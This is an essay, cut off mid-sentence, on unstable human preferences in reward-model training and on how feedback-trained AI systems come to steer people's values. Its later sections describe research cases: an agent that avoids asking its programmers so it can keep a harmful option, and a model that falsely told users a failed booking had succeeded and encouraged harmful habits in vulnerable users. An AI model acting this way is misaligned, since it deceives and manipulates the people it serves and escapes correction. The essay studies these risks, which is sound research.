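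To test whether people had changed their minds for reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked whether the changes lasted. Someone persuaded by an argument should give her new answer again a week later. In fact, people who had changed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again before the third. This is what fluctuation around a fixed leaning would produce. The man who picks A with a probability of 0.9 has an 18 per cent chance of switching between any two rounds. But if he switched between the first and second, his chance of switching again is

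(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5

because the only ways to switch twice are A, B, A and B, A, B. If he did not switch the first time, his chance of doing so the second time is only about 11 per cent.

Participants' own accounts were consistent with this. About 16 per cent said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change their ratings. Some participants may have had reasons they had forgotten by the third round, but it's hard to believe that most of the changes came from reflection.

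Answers also became steadier. The correlation between a person's ratings was 0.66 from the first round to the second and 0.74 from the second to the third, and the share of ratings that changed at all fell from 49 to 43 per cent. Perhaps people had begun to remember what they said, or had settled on a view because someone kept asking. Either would be an effect of the measurement, although in the data it looks like an improvement. The 47 people missing from the third round may also have had the least stable opinions.

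### Data that would separate the explanations

In all these experiments, everyone in the later sessions had also taken part in earlier ones. So when participants used fewer features in their fifth session, they may have reflected on what mattered, grown tired of choosing between kidney patients, or come to care about different things because they had already made 240 of these choices. The experiments show that answers change, and sometimes how, but they cannot show how much of the change comes from asking.

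The most useful addition would be a group of late starters, who have their first session on the day that other participants have their fifth. Since late starters cannot distinguish fatigue from a real change of view, the researchers should also invite the regular participants back after a month's rest. A further group could spend four sessions choosing between flats to rent and then have one session on kidney patients. Suppose regular participants use fewer features by their fifth session. The other results should then depend on the cause:

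| People tested | If the regulars were tired of questionnaires | If the questions changed their views | If outside events changed everyone's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late starters | Use many features | Use many features | Use few features |
| Regulars after a month's rest | Use many features again | Still use few | Still use few |
| People who had compared flats | Use few features | Use many features | Use few features |

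Real results would be less tidy, because several causes can act at once and a change of view may fade during the month. Researchers could also compare answers to repeated pairs within a session and between sessions. The kidney experiments collected the data for this, since most participants saw each repeated pair twice in a session. If a person contradicts herself as often within 20 minutes as over a week, the contradictions are probably noise. More contradictions over a week would suggest drift. Placing some repeats near the beginning of a session and others near the end would show whether people simplify as they tire.

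None of this shows which rule a participant would stand by. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. But people readily give reasons for choices they never made, so it may be better to describe a participant's early and late rules to her without saying which is which, and ask which one should decide who gets a kidney. The people who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with the steadiest choices tended to claim that more features mattered than appeared to affect their choices. They may have preferred a rule that used more features but been too tired to apply it, or they may have overestimated how many features they considered.

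Such an experiment would be expensive because few people stay to the end. If only 132 in 1,410 complete five sessions, a group of 400 finishers requires about 4,300 recruits. The finishers will also be unusually patient, so comparing them with late starters, who attend only one session, would confuse the effect of patience with the effect of asking. The people who compare flats are a fairer comparison because they must also complete five sessions for their answers to count.

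## Training a model on answers that have shifted

Developers seldom have the control groups needed to determine why people's answers changed, but they still have to train on the answers. The easiest approach is to pool early and late answers and fit one reward model to them. That works if the changes are noise, but if people's views have actually changed, the model may learn a preference that neither the early nor the late respondents hold.

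### What pooling does

Written out, the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models usually rely on is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is a response's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 0.85 means that A wins about 70 per cent of the time.

For each comparison, training penalises the model by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the response that the person chose. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals p. The fitted gap is therefore

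r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose people compare the same two responses in an early round and in a late round of equal size.

| Answers used | A wins | Gap (r_A − r_B) |
|---|---|---|
| Early round | 70% | 0.85 |
| Late round | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both, pooled equally | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled model has a mild preference for A, which the later respondents reject. Its score would also be 0.20 if nobody had changed their mind and everybody wavered, choosing A 55 per cent of the time, or if 55 people in 100 always chose A and the rest always chose B. We can't tell from the score which of these happened.

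Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong one. When developers adjust the language model to earn high scores, they usually subtract a penalty, with strength τ, for moving away from its original behaviour. Under this rule, the ideal model multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/τ). *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024), a study of training on preferences that change over time, uses a τ of 0.1 in its experiments with language models. With that value, a model that originally gave A and B equally often would give A 88 per cent of the time after training on the pooled answers, even to the late respondents, most of whom prefer B. Trained on the late answers alone, it would give B 98 per cent of the time.

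### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how often annotators contradict themselves in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified similar items using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

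Many of these pairs are not contradictions. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 pairs involved identical prompts, but the annotator also saw the same reply in only 65. Giving different scores to different replies is not inconsistent. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In an appendix that uses a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9 per cent are inconsistent. PRISM shows people several models' replies to one prompt, so many of these pairs probably compare different replies too.

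The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, which up to 100 people rated. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Two similar requests may therefore differ in harm by design, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that four of the seven pairs do. In one of these, people rated a request for the personal details a school keeps about its pupils 23 points more harmful, on average, than a question about how the school records grades. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are differences in the direction the researchers expected.

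The researchers also made a stricter count, which includes only differences of more than 30 points between requests that mean the same thing and of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between requests that don't. This leaves 78 cases, or 11.6 per cent. Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems produced the most inconsistent ratings. About a quarter of the annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, and one gave them 100 and 0. A gap of 100 points between these two seems hard to defend, even though a single researcher decided which requests meant the same thing.

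Shifts that exceed the 15-point threshold may still be ordinary noise. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, which they take to be more than ordinary noise. But if such shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32 per cent of them will exceed one standard deviation, whatever its size. Larger shifts are stronger evidence of something more than noise. In a wider pool of PluriHarms pairs, 14.7 per cent of the differences were at least twice the annotator's own standard deviation, compared with about 5 per cent on a bell curve.

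To find out what caused the inconsistencies, the researchers sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 91 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content were classed as non-attitudes, which the researchers regard as evidence that the categories capture something real. But this result was almost inevitable, because they had sorted the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

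Context may also explain some of the 44 cases. One annotator scored the same "You're welcome" reply 100 once and 50 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM's ratings as holistic, so she may have been judging the preceding conversations, one of which may have been better than the other. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how often people gave an identical reply the same score twice.

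### Whom a filter removes

If some annotators produce mostly noise, a developer might leave them out. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6 per cent of requests. For this analysis they used a different measure of inconsistency:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of her ratings

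A theme is a topic such as privacy or self-harm, and the random set has as many ratings as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme.

But people can have good reasons to rate requests on the same theme differently. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every request that mentions self-harm, while another gives 10 to those that seem to come from somebody worried about a friend and 90 to the rest. The second annotator will tend to have a higher ratio, even though she hasn't contradicted herself. Since PluriHarms deliberately includes requests at every level of harm, the ratio may partly measure how finely people distinguish between requests.

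That could explain the most worrying result, which is that annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But people who condemn everything on a topic would produce the same correlation, because they have low ratios and give high harm ratings on average. If they are the cause, the filter removes the real views of people who make exceptions.

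The 18.6 per cent is also hard to reproduce from the paper's details. In a simulation described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3 per cent, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 18.7 per cent, which may be where the published figure comes from, but no filter would make both changes at once. The paper also states that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

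Filtering out inconsistent raters seems unlikely to silence a particular social group. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings and that more educated people gave lower ones, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predict who is inconsistent. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures would produce a better reward model.

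### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In Wu's experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On four of the 20, after the person chose, the next page showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. People objected in 18 of the 200 cases and failed to notice the other 91 per cent of swaps. This does not imply that most preference labels are wrong.

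The label in a training set would be the person's choice, which was made before the swap. So the 91 per cent measures how often people overlook an error introduced after they choose, not how often they choose wrongly. Wu mentions a real error of this kind, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data. The bug went unnoticed for months, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

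Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. The main measure was the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. For a small model, this gap halved when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong, and for a model about 23 times larger, it halved when 33 per cent were wrong. But pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

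The Bradley-Terry formula predicts roughly this. If labels flip at random with probability e, a response that should win a share p of the comparisons wins

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.16, the share falls to 77 per cent and the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.22. The gap has almost halved, but the better response still scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures.

Developers could make up for the smaller gaps by lowering τ if every gap shrank in the same proportion, but the flipped labels also changed what the models responded to. The correlation between a reply's score and its length, a superficial feature, rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent flipped. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, models trained on more flipped labels picked worse ones, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. Choosing by a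 model trained with half the labels flipped was no better than choosing at random, as expected, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which reply people preferred.

Unlike random flips, shifts in people's answers are more common on close choices, as the kidney experiments showed. When Wu flipped the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest score gaps, the small model disagreed with the original one on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with only 23 per cent when he flipped the 30 per cent with the largest gaps. This suggests that instability could do more damage than the random flips imply. But Wu reversed every label in the close group, whereas people who can't decide between two replies will answer both ways, which weakens the signal without reversing it.

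### Matching the remedy to the change

When nobody knows why answers changed, a developer's safest option is to keep the rounds separate, train one reward model on each, and see where the models disagree. Each model then has less data, and she would need at least 670 comparisons in each round just to distinguish a fall from 70 to 65 per cent from chance. Training a single model on all the rounds, with the time of each answer as an input, would avoid splitting the data, but adding the time to the prompt hardly helped when Son and colleagues tried it.

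If she has decided that the later answers are the better data, she can give them more weight. In the pooling example, counting every late answer twice brings the share for A down to 50 per cent and the gap to zero. Son and colleagues do this gradually. They multiply the penalty for an answer from time t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, an answer counts half as much as the newest one when it is about 14 steps older. The price is again less data, since 100 equally large steps weighted in this way carry about as much information as 39 unweighted ones.

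Son and colleagues tested the method on a language model using simulated changes in preferences. In one test, the preferences shifted gradually from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians over 100 steps. The weighted method predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with around 55 per cent for ordinary training. When the preferences switched abruptly and late, the advantage reached 20 percentage points, and when nothing changed, the weighting did no harm. Because the experimenters had defined the newest preferences as the correct ones, these results show that the method can follow a change, but not that it should.

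Son and colleagues point out that developers could also discount answers by their distance from any chosen moment, so someone who shares Armstrong's view could centre the weights on the first round. But a measurement effect depends on how many questions a person has already answered, which is hard to infer from the date. If new annotators join every week, many of the most recent answers will be people's first. To undo an effect of asking, the weights should depend on how many comparisons each annotator had already made.

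Noise-robust training suits a different problem, in which people have steady preferences and some labels are simply wrong. If labels flip at random with a known probability e, the true share follows from the observed one, p′:

p = (p′ − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting for label errors can backfire when views have changed. Suppose a developer sees the pooled 55 per cent for A and assumes that a fifth of the labels are errors. The correction raises the share to 58 per cent and the gap from 0.20 to 0.34, which takes the model further from what the late respondents want. Researchers have proposed losses that include such corrections. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026), which Wu cites, uses one that adapts to each example. Wu doubts that these methods can repair labels whose errors depend on how the question was asked, because they all assume that the pattern of errors is identifiable.

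Researchers can estimate e from repeated items, because two answers to the same item differ with probability 2e(1 − e). These repeats should fall within one session, since otherwise any change of view between sessions counts as error. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of the items, with at least 20 others in between and 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random, but for an annotator who agrees with herself 80 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, which is too wide for ranking annotators or weighting each one precisely.

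Filtering makes the most sense for items that nobody could have a view about. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving greetings and similar exchanges out of preference data, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable. This discards an annotator's erratic scores for greetings but keeps her opinions on everything else. Filtering out an annotator requires stronger evidence, such as her giving high scores to replies that only repeat the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend that a person review the flagged cases before excluding anything.

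Soft labels record how divided the answers were. If 55 per cent of answers favour A, a majority vote records only that A won. The training penalty then keeps falling as the gap between the model's scores for A and B grows, so the model becomes far too confident. With a soft label of 0.55, the gap stops growing at 0.20. This improves on majority votes, but pooling the individual answers gives the same result, so soft labels don't help with drift. They work best when one person's repeated answers lean steadily one way.

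Written reasons could reveal why an answer changed. If an annotator rejects a reply she approved last month and explains that it leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, anyone can check this, and her later answer deserves more weight. Many of the reasons in Wu's results were less useful. Of the 200 explanations given after a swap, 71 were too vague to match with either reply. Another 42 defended the reply the person had rejected, and one participant praised a reply that called Lucifer a planet as "specific and accurate". But 69 described the reply the person had chosen, without mentioning the swap. Developers could therefore catch some recording errors that annotators had missed by comparing reasons with labels. Developers should ask for reasons only after recording the choice, and only from some annotators, because arguing for an answer can entrench it.

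Some developers replace annotators with AI judges, which do not get tired but can be swayed in other ways. Wu had 15 models from 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of replies, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when its first answer had given no reasons, one of these nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Disagreement had a stronger effect. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time. This matters less if a judge gives a single verdict that nobody challenges, but it rules out checking a verdict by questioning the judge.

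### Teaching people to fit the formula

Developers can try to get answers that suit the algorithm, rather than correcting the answers afterwards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing this, the mildest of which was changing the wording of the question. The participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared short stretches of two routes.

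People can judge a vehicle's route by the points earned so far or by the quality of the decisions. After three moves, a vehicle that detoured to collect a coin has −2 points, while one that headed straight for a distant goal has −3, though the second may have made better decisions. An algorithm that assumes people use one standard will learn the wrong rewards if they use the other.

When the experimenters displayed the relevant number beside each route, people's choices followed it, but nobody has such numbers outside a game. Training people to work out the number themselves also clearly affected their choices, though each group had only ten people. In a second game with different rules, people trained to count points still did so, but training in judging decisions had no measurable effect on choices. The experimenters suspect that the calculation had tired people out. Changing the question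 had small effects, and one wording significantly moved people towards a standard the experimenters had not intended.

In the first game, people trained to count points matched the points formula more closely than untrained people did, yet the algorithm learned less accurate rewards from their answers. The experimenters attribute this to the mathematical difficulty of working back from point totals to the rewards behind them. A developer who checked only how well the formula fitted the answers would have thought the training had succeeded.

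The experimenters say they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying values. This is convincing in the game, because they had taught everyone the same scoring rules and so could check what the algorithm learned against the right answer. The same would hold for annotators who apply a fixed set of rules, such as a company's policy on medical advice, and training them would improve the measurement.

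This argument is less convincing when the annotators' own values are the target. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should put his savings into his brother's business. One reply encourages him, and the other tells him to look at the accounts first. If an annotator is asked which reply has better immediate outcomes, she may pick the first, because it will please him and keep the peace in the family. If she is asked which reflects better decision-making, she will probably pick the second. She cares about both, and the wording determines which one the reward model learns. Her values may be the same afterwards, but the developer has changed what the question measures.

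Simply asking "Which do you prefer?" doesn't avoid this entirely, since people then choose a standard for themselves. The paper cites experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed that their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it better norms. The experimenters suggest collecting answers under more than one standard. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it if people are judging outcomes, but buying the ticket was a mistake if they are judging decisions. Both answers together give an algorithm more information than either one alone. A developer could put each version of the question to a random half of the annotators, which would also show how much the wording matters. Training all of them to use the same standard would produce tidier data but wouldn't reveal that effect.

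## When the learning system gains by moving the answers

A developer who words a question badly may shift the answers by accident, but she has no reason to repeat the mistake. An AI assistant chooses the wording of its own questions, and its developers may train it using scores based on how satisfied people say they are. Training then makes questions that raise those scores more common, even if nobody intended it.

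Suppose ten wordings of a question each shift people's ratings by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who picks a wording blindly will not bias the ratings on average, but a system that tries all ten and keeps the one with the highest ratings will raise them by about 1.5 points, the average maximum of ten such draws.

Suppose an assistant is booking a holiday for a woman who values a walking tour (A) at 6 and a cruise (B) at 5. If it first asks her, "Do you really want to spend your only week off in the rain?", she will value the tour at 3 and the cruise at 9.

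| What the assistant does | Score by her first values | Score by her values at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Books the tour without asking | 6 | 6 |
| Books the cruise without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Asks, then books the tour | 6 | 3 |
| Asks, then books the cruise | 5 | 9 |

If the goal is her satisfaction at the end, the assistant should ask the question and book the cruise, which she first ranked lower. By her first values, it should book the tour, and asking makes no difference. Averaging the two scores doesn't remove the incentive to ask, because asking and booking the cruise scores 7, while booking the tour without asking scores 6. The tour would score higher only if her first values had more than three quarters of the weight.

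The numbers don't show that the assistant harmed her. She may hate rain and have forgotten about it. But the assistant would have asked the question even if she didn't, because it aims for a particular answer that it gains from. Such an aim is one of the warning signs of an illegitimate change.

### Agents that avoid asking

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses this incentive in an agent that learns its values from people while already acting on the values it has. If the agent can predict people's answers, it can get the ones it wants by choosing whom to ask, when and how. It might wait until someone is tired, or pick hypothetical cases that favour one answer. For example, if it would gain from permission to sacrifice a few people to save many, it could ask about diverting the trolley but never about pushing a man in front of it.

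His main example is deliberately absurd. An agent assigns probability 0.5 to the view that it should bake cakes and 0.5 to the view that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. It already knows they would tell it to bake.

If it asks, it becomes certain about cakes and bakes one: 1 × 1 = 1
If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

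So the system doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, because the same answer would then raise its score.

Something has gone wrong if the agent knows what it would learn and remains undecided. Armstrong therefore proposed a rule he called conservation of expected ethics. For every value system u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

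In other words, the agent's actions must not change the probability it expects to assign to u later. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already be certain about cakes, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

An agent can satisfy this rule and still avoid asking the programmers. Suppose it doesn't yet know which option is easier, and expects the programmers to say that the harder one is right. Cakes and deaths are still equally probable on average, so the agent satisfies the rule, but asking lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong closed this gap by requiring the equation to hold given any fact, including which option is easier. He did not know how to build such an agent, and he thought the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

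He also offered a cruder method, which compensates the agent whenever its values change. When it switches from values u to values v, its score becomes

v − (what it expected to achieve by v) + (what it would have expected by u)

If the holiday assistant expects 9 after the leading question and 6 without it, it gets 9 − 9 + 6 = 6, so it gains nothing by asking. But it also has no extra reason to ask useful questions or to protect the mechanism through which people update its values. It would also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

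The argument that a sensible agent would need none of this assumes that people's values already exist, and that someone can define them for the agent as something its actions can't affect. Under those assumptions, an agent that understood its task would see that it learns less about what people value from answers it has steered. It would avoid steering them for the same reason scientists don't doctor their data to confirm a hypothesis.

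Armstrong doubts that most values are so definite. He thinks the Americans whose answer about communist reporters depended on the question order had no true answer. Mood or chance can decide which moral principle people apply to a new issue, and a capable system could arrange the chance events that suit it. But if it ignored everything that depends on chance, it would often have no values left to learn. Someone therefore has to choose which influences count, and that choice is itself a value judgment. For example, Armstrong asks whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. He answers that it depends on whether they want it to, which they will probably decide when sober.

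### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined two kinds of protection. A reward function R scores every complete history h, meaning everything the agent does and observes. A learning process gives the probability P(R | h) that R is the right function after that history. The process is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possibilities, does not depend on its policy π, the rule by which it chooses actions:

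Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R is the same for every π

This must hold from every point in the history onwards. Uninfluenceable learning satisfies a stronger condition. The right reward function depends only on the environment μ, which the agent can find out about but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

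| What the child knows | Type of learning | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not what they will say | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, because both reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career whenever the parents disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

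In the last case the child will even give up points to get the easier goal. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. The holiday assistant's learning is riggable too, because it learns that she prefers the cruise if it asks one question, but would have stayed with the tour if it hadn't asked.

When a learning process is unriggable, the agent can't change the average of the goals it might learn, but it can still change which goal it learns in a particular case. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal without changing sides. A win for white and a win for black remain equally likely goals, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will reverse the goal because losing on purpose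 is much easier than winning.

In a simulation of this example, the child was a robot on a small grid. The father stood closer than the mother, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, and the mother's answer was treated as correct. A robot that accepted either parent's answer went to the father. By its own measure its expected reward was 5.2, but judged by the mother's answer it averaged only 2.45. A robot that counted only the mother's answer walked further and got 5.0.

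Uninfluenceable learning prevents such mistakes, but developers have to decide in advance what counts as evidence. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the woman really changes her mind about walking tours, an assistant that can't be influenced through her may have no way to take that into account, but one that can take it into account may have a reason to change her mind itself.

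Their proposed solution uses a counterfactual. Developers could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what the person would have written. For the holiday, the target would be what the woman would have wanted if the assistant had never spoken to her. Only answers the system has not optimised count as evidence. As with Armstrong's first reactions, the system has to estimate most of these answers, and a wrong estimate could mislead it as badly as a leading question.

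### Eight targets for a person who changes

The counterfactual target gives no credit for changes the assistant helped to bring about, including good ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore model the changes themselves. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five components:

- the possible states of the world, s
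- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions the AI can take, a
- the probabilities of the next s and θ after each action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want more of them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur has a total of 0 after two exposures and 100 after three. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system scores higher by exposing him three or more times.

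The model does not determine which version of Bob should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets. The table applies each one to the holiday and gives the main weakness they found.

| Whose values count | Best plan for the holiday | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment (real-time) | Ask, then book the cruise | It can pay to change people early and collect the reward later |
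| The person's at the end (final) | Ask, then book the cruise | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start (initial) | Book the tour | Early views become locked in, and the system may still change people |
| Those the person would have had without the system (natural shifts) | Book the tour | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still change them |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on their development forbidden (constrained real-time) | Book the tour without the leading question | Often only inaction remains |
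| The person's now, ignoring the future (myopic) | No gain from asking if the booking is a later step | Less capable, and quick tricks still pay |
| One set chosen as correct (privileged) | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible set, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction (ParetoUD) | The tour, if she would otherwise book it herself | Often only inaction remains |

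How safe the last target, ParetoUD, is depends on what counts as inaction, though it looks the safest of the targets. If the woman would have no holiday without the assistant, either holiday is better than none by both sets of values. Neither holiday is better than the other by both sets, so ParetoUD allows the cruise as well, even after the leading question.

A system scored by people's initial values can still have reason to change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows his initial values encourages him to become one. He then comes to dislike the life, but the system keeps him at it because it is still scored by his initial values. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts working with him, the same target gives it reason to keep him one and to win him back if he recovers.

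Forbidding all influence would also prevent useful actions. Cognitive states include beliefs, so telling the woman that a landslide has closed the walking route would count as influence if she would not otherwise have heard. Limiting how far ahead the system plans prevents slow manipulation that takes many steps, but it can lead the system to favor clickbait, because the clicks come before people lose trust.

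Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how people's values will change, and they still find no target that works everywhere.

### Tests on simulated people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested penalties for recommender systems that shift users' preferences away from a baseline. These systems choose what people see in an online feed, and companies increasingly train them for long-term engagement. In a simulation, such training pushed users towards similar preferences that made their choices more predictable and engagement easier to get.

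The researchers then changed the score so that the system also had to recommend items that users would have liked under their initial preferences and under their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed from a random feed. The total value of the recommended items, judged by users' initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement, judged by their current preferences, fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this drop as slight, but it is almost 30 per cent, and a company that depends on engagement might refuse to accept it.

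The experiment simulated users with a model in which manipulating them benefited the recommender. It therefore shows that a penalty can work, but doesn't measure how often real recommenders need one. The random feed used as the baseline also influences people, and only roughly approximates having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues intended it as a cautious starting point and accepted that it would penalise some harmless changes.

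Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that similar incentives affected a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go in such weather. Nobody had told the model to ask this question, which is very close to the invented one about rain.

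In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users rated the model highly for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to do so with those users and to treat everyone else properly. A test on typical users would probably miss this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did. Adding safety examples to the training data, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

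These users were language models too, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify among real users, although people reveal a good deal in conversation. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users would give such ratings.

### How far a conversation can move someone

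The risk depends on how much a conversation can change a person's values. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, pointed out that people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute talk with someone who disagrees with them, but generally object to brainwashing. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to brainwash someone through such a talk. If so, asking people beforehand whether they accept these conversations is not enough, since they may say yes only because they assume ten minutes can't change much.

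Experiments from 2026 show much smaller effects than that. In Frantzi and colleagues' ten-minute conversations about feminism, the side the chatbot argued for made a difference of 1.34 points out of 10. The invented question about rain moved two ratings by 3 and 4 points. But the woman's first ratings were only one point apart, so a shift of 1.34 in her rating of the cruise would have been enough to reverse her choice. The chatbot's developers also had not trained it to produce that particular shift.

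Such effects may also be short-lived, as they were in the advice experiment by Rahman and colleagues. That is reassuring about lasting value drift, but it does little to weaken the incentive, because a system rated at the end of the conversation gets its reward before the effect wears off.

### Letting someone else ask, or limiting the change

Developers can weaken the incentive by letting someone else choose the questions. An interviewer with nothing to gain could ask the woman about holidays, and the developers could score the assistant only on what she tells the interviewer. Kanwal and Tran's model makes a related distinction between the AI's actions and what designers and institutions control, which is how a system presents options and asks for input.

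Asking the questions separately is not enough if the assistant talks to her first, because it can change what she tells the interviewer. The developers would have to interview her before she uses it, or interview similar people who have never used it. Withholding the assistant from a random group would also provide the baseline that several of Carroll and colleagues' targets need, but only for a population. An outside interviewer also can't follow up on what comes up in her conversations with the assistant. An interviewer who works for the company that sells it may have reasons to prefer high ratings.

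In their own proposal, Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people and try to govern how. They suggest five constraints. A system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse the results of its influence afterwards. It should influence them only within limits, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

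Two of these would do little for the woman on the cruise. She would endorse the result afterwards, since the question changed the values by which she judges it, and the question need not have given her any false belief. Most of the protection has to come from the limit on influence. If θ_t stands for her preferences at time t, π for the assistant's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy, the influence at that time is

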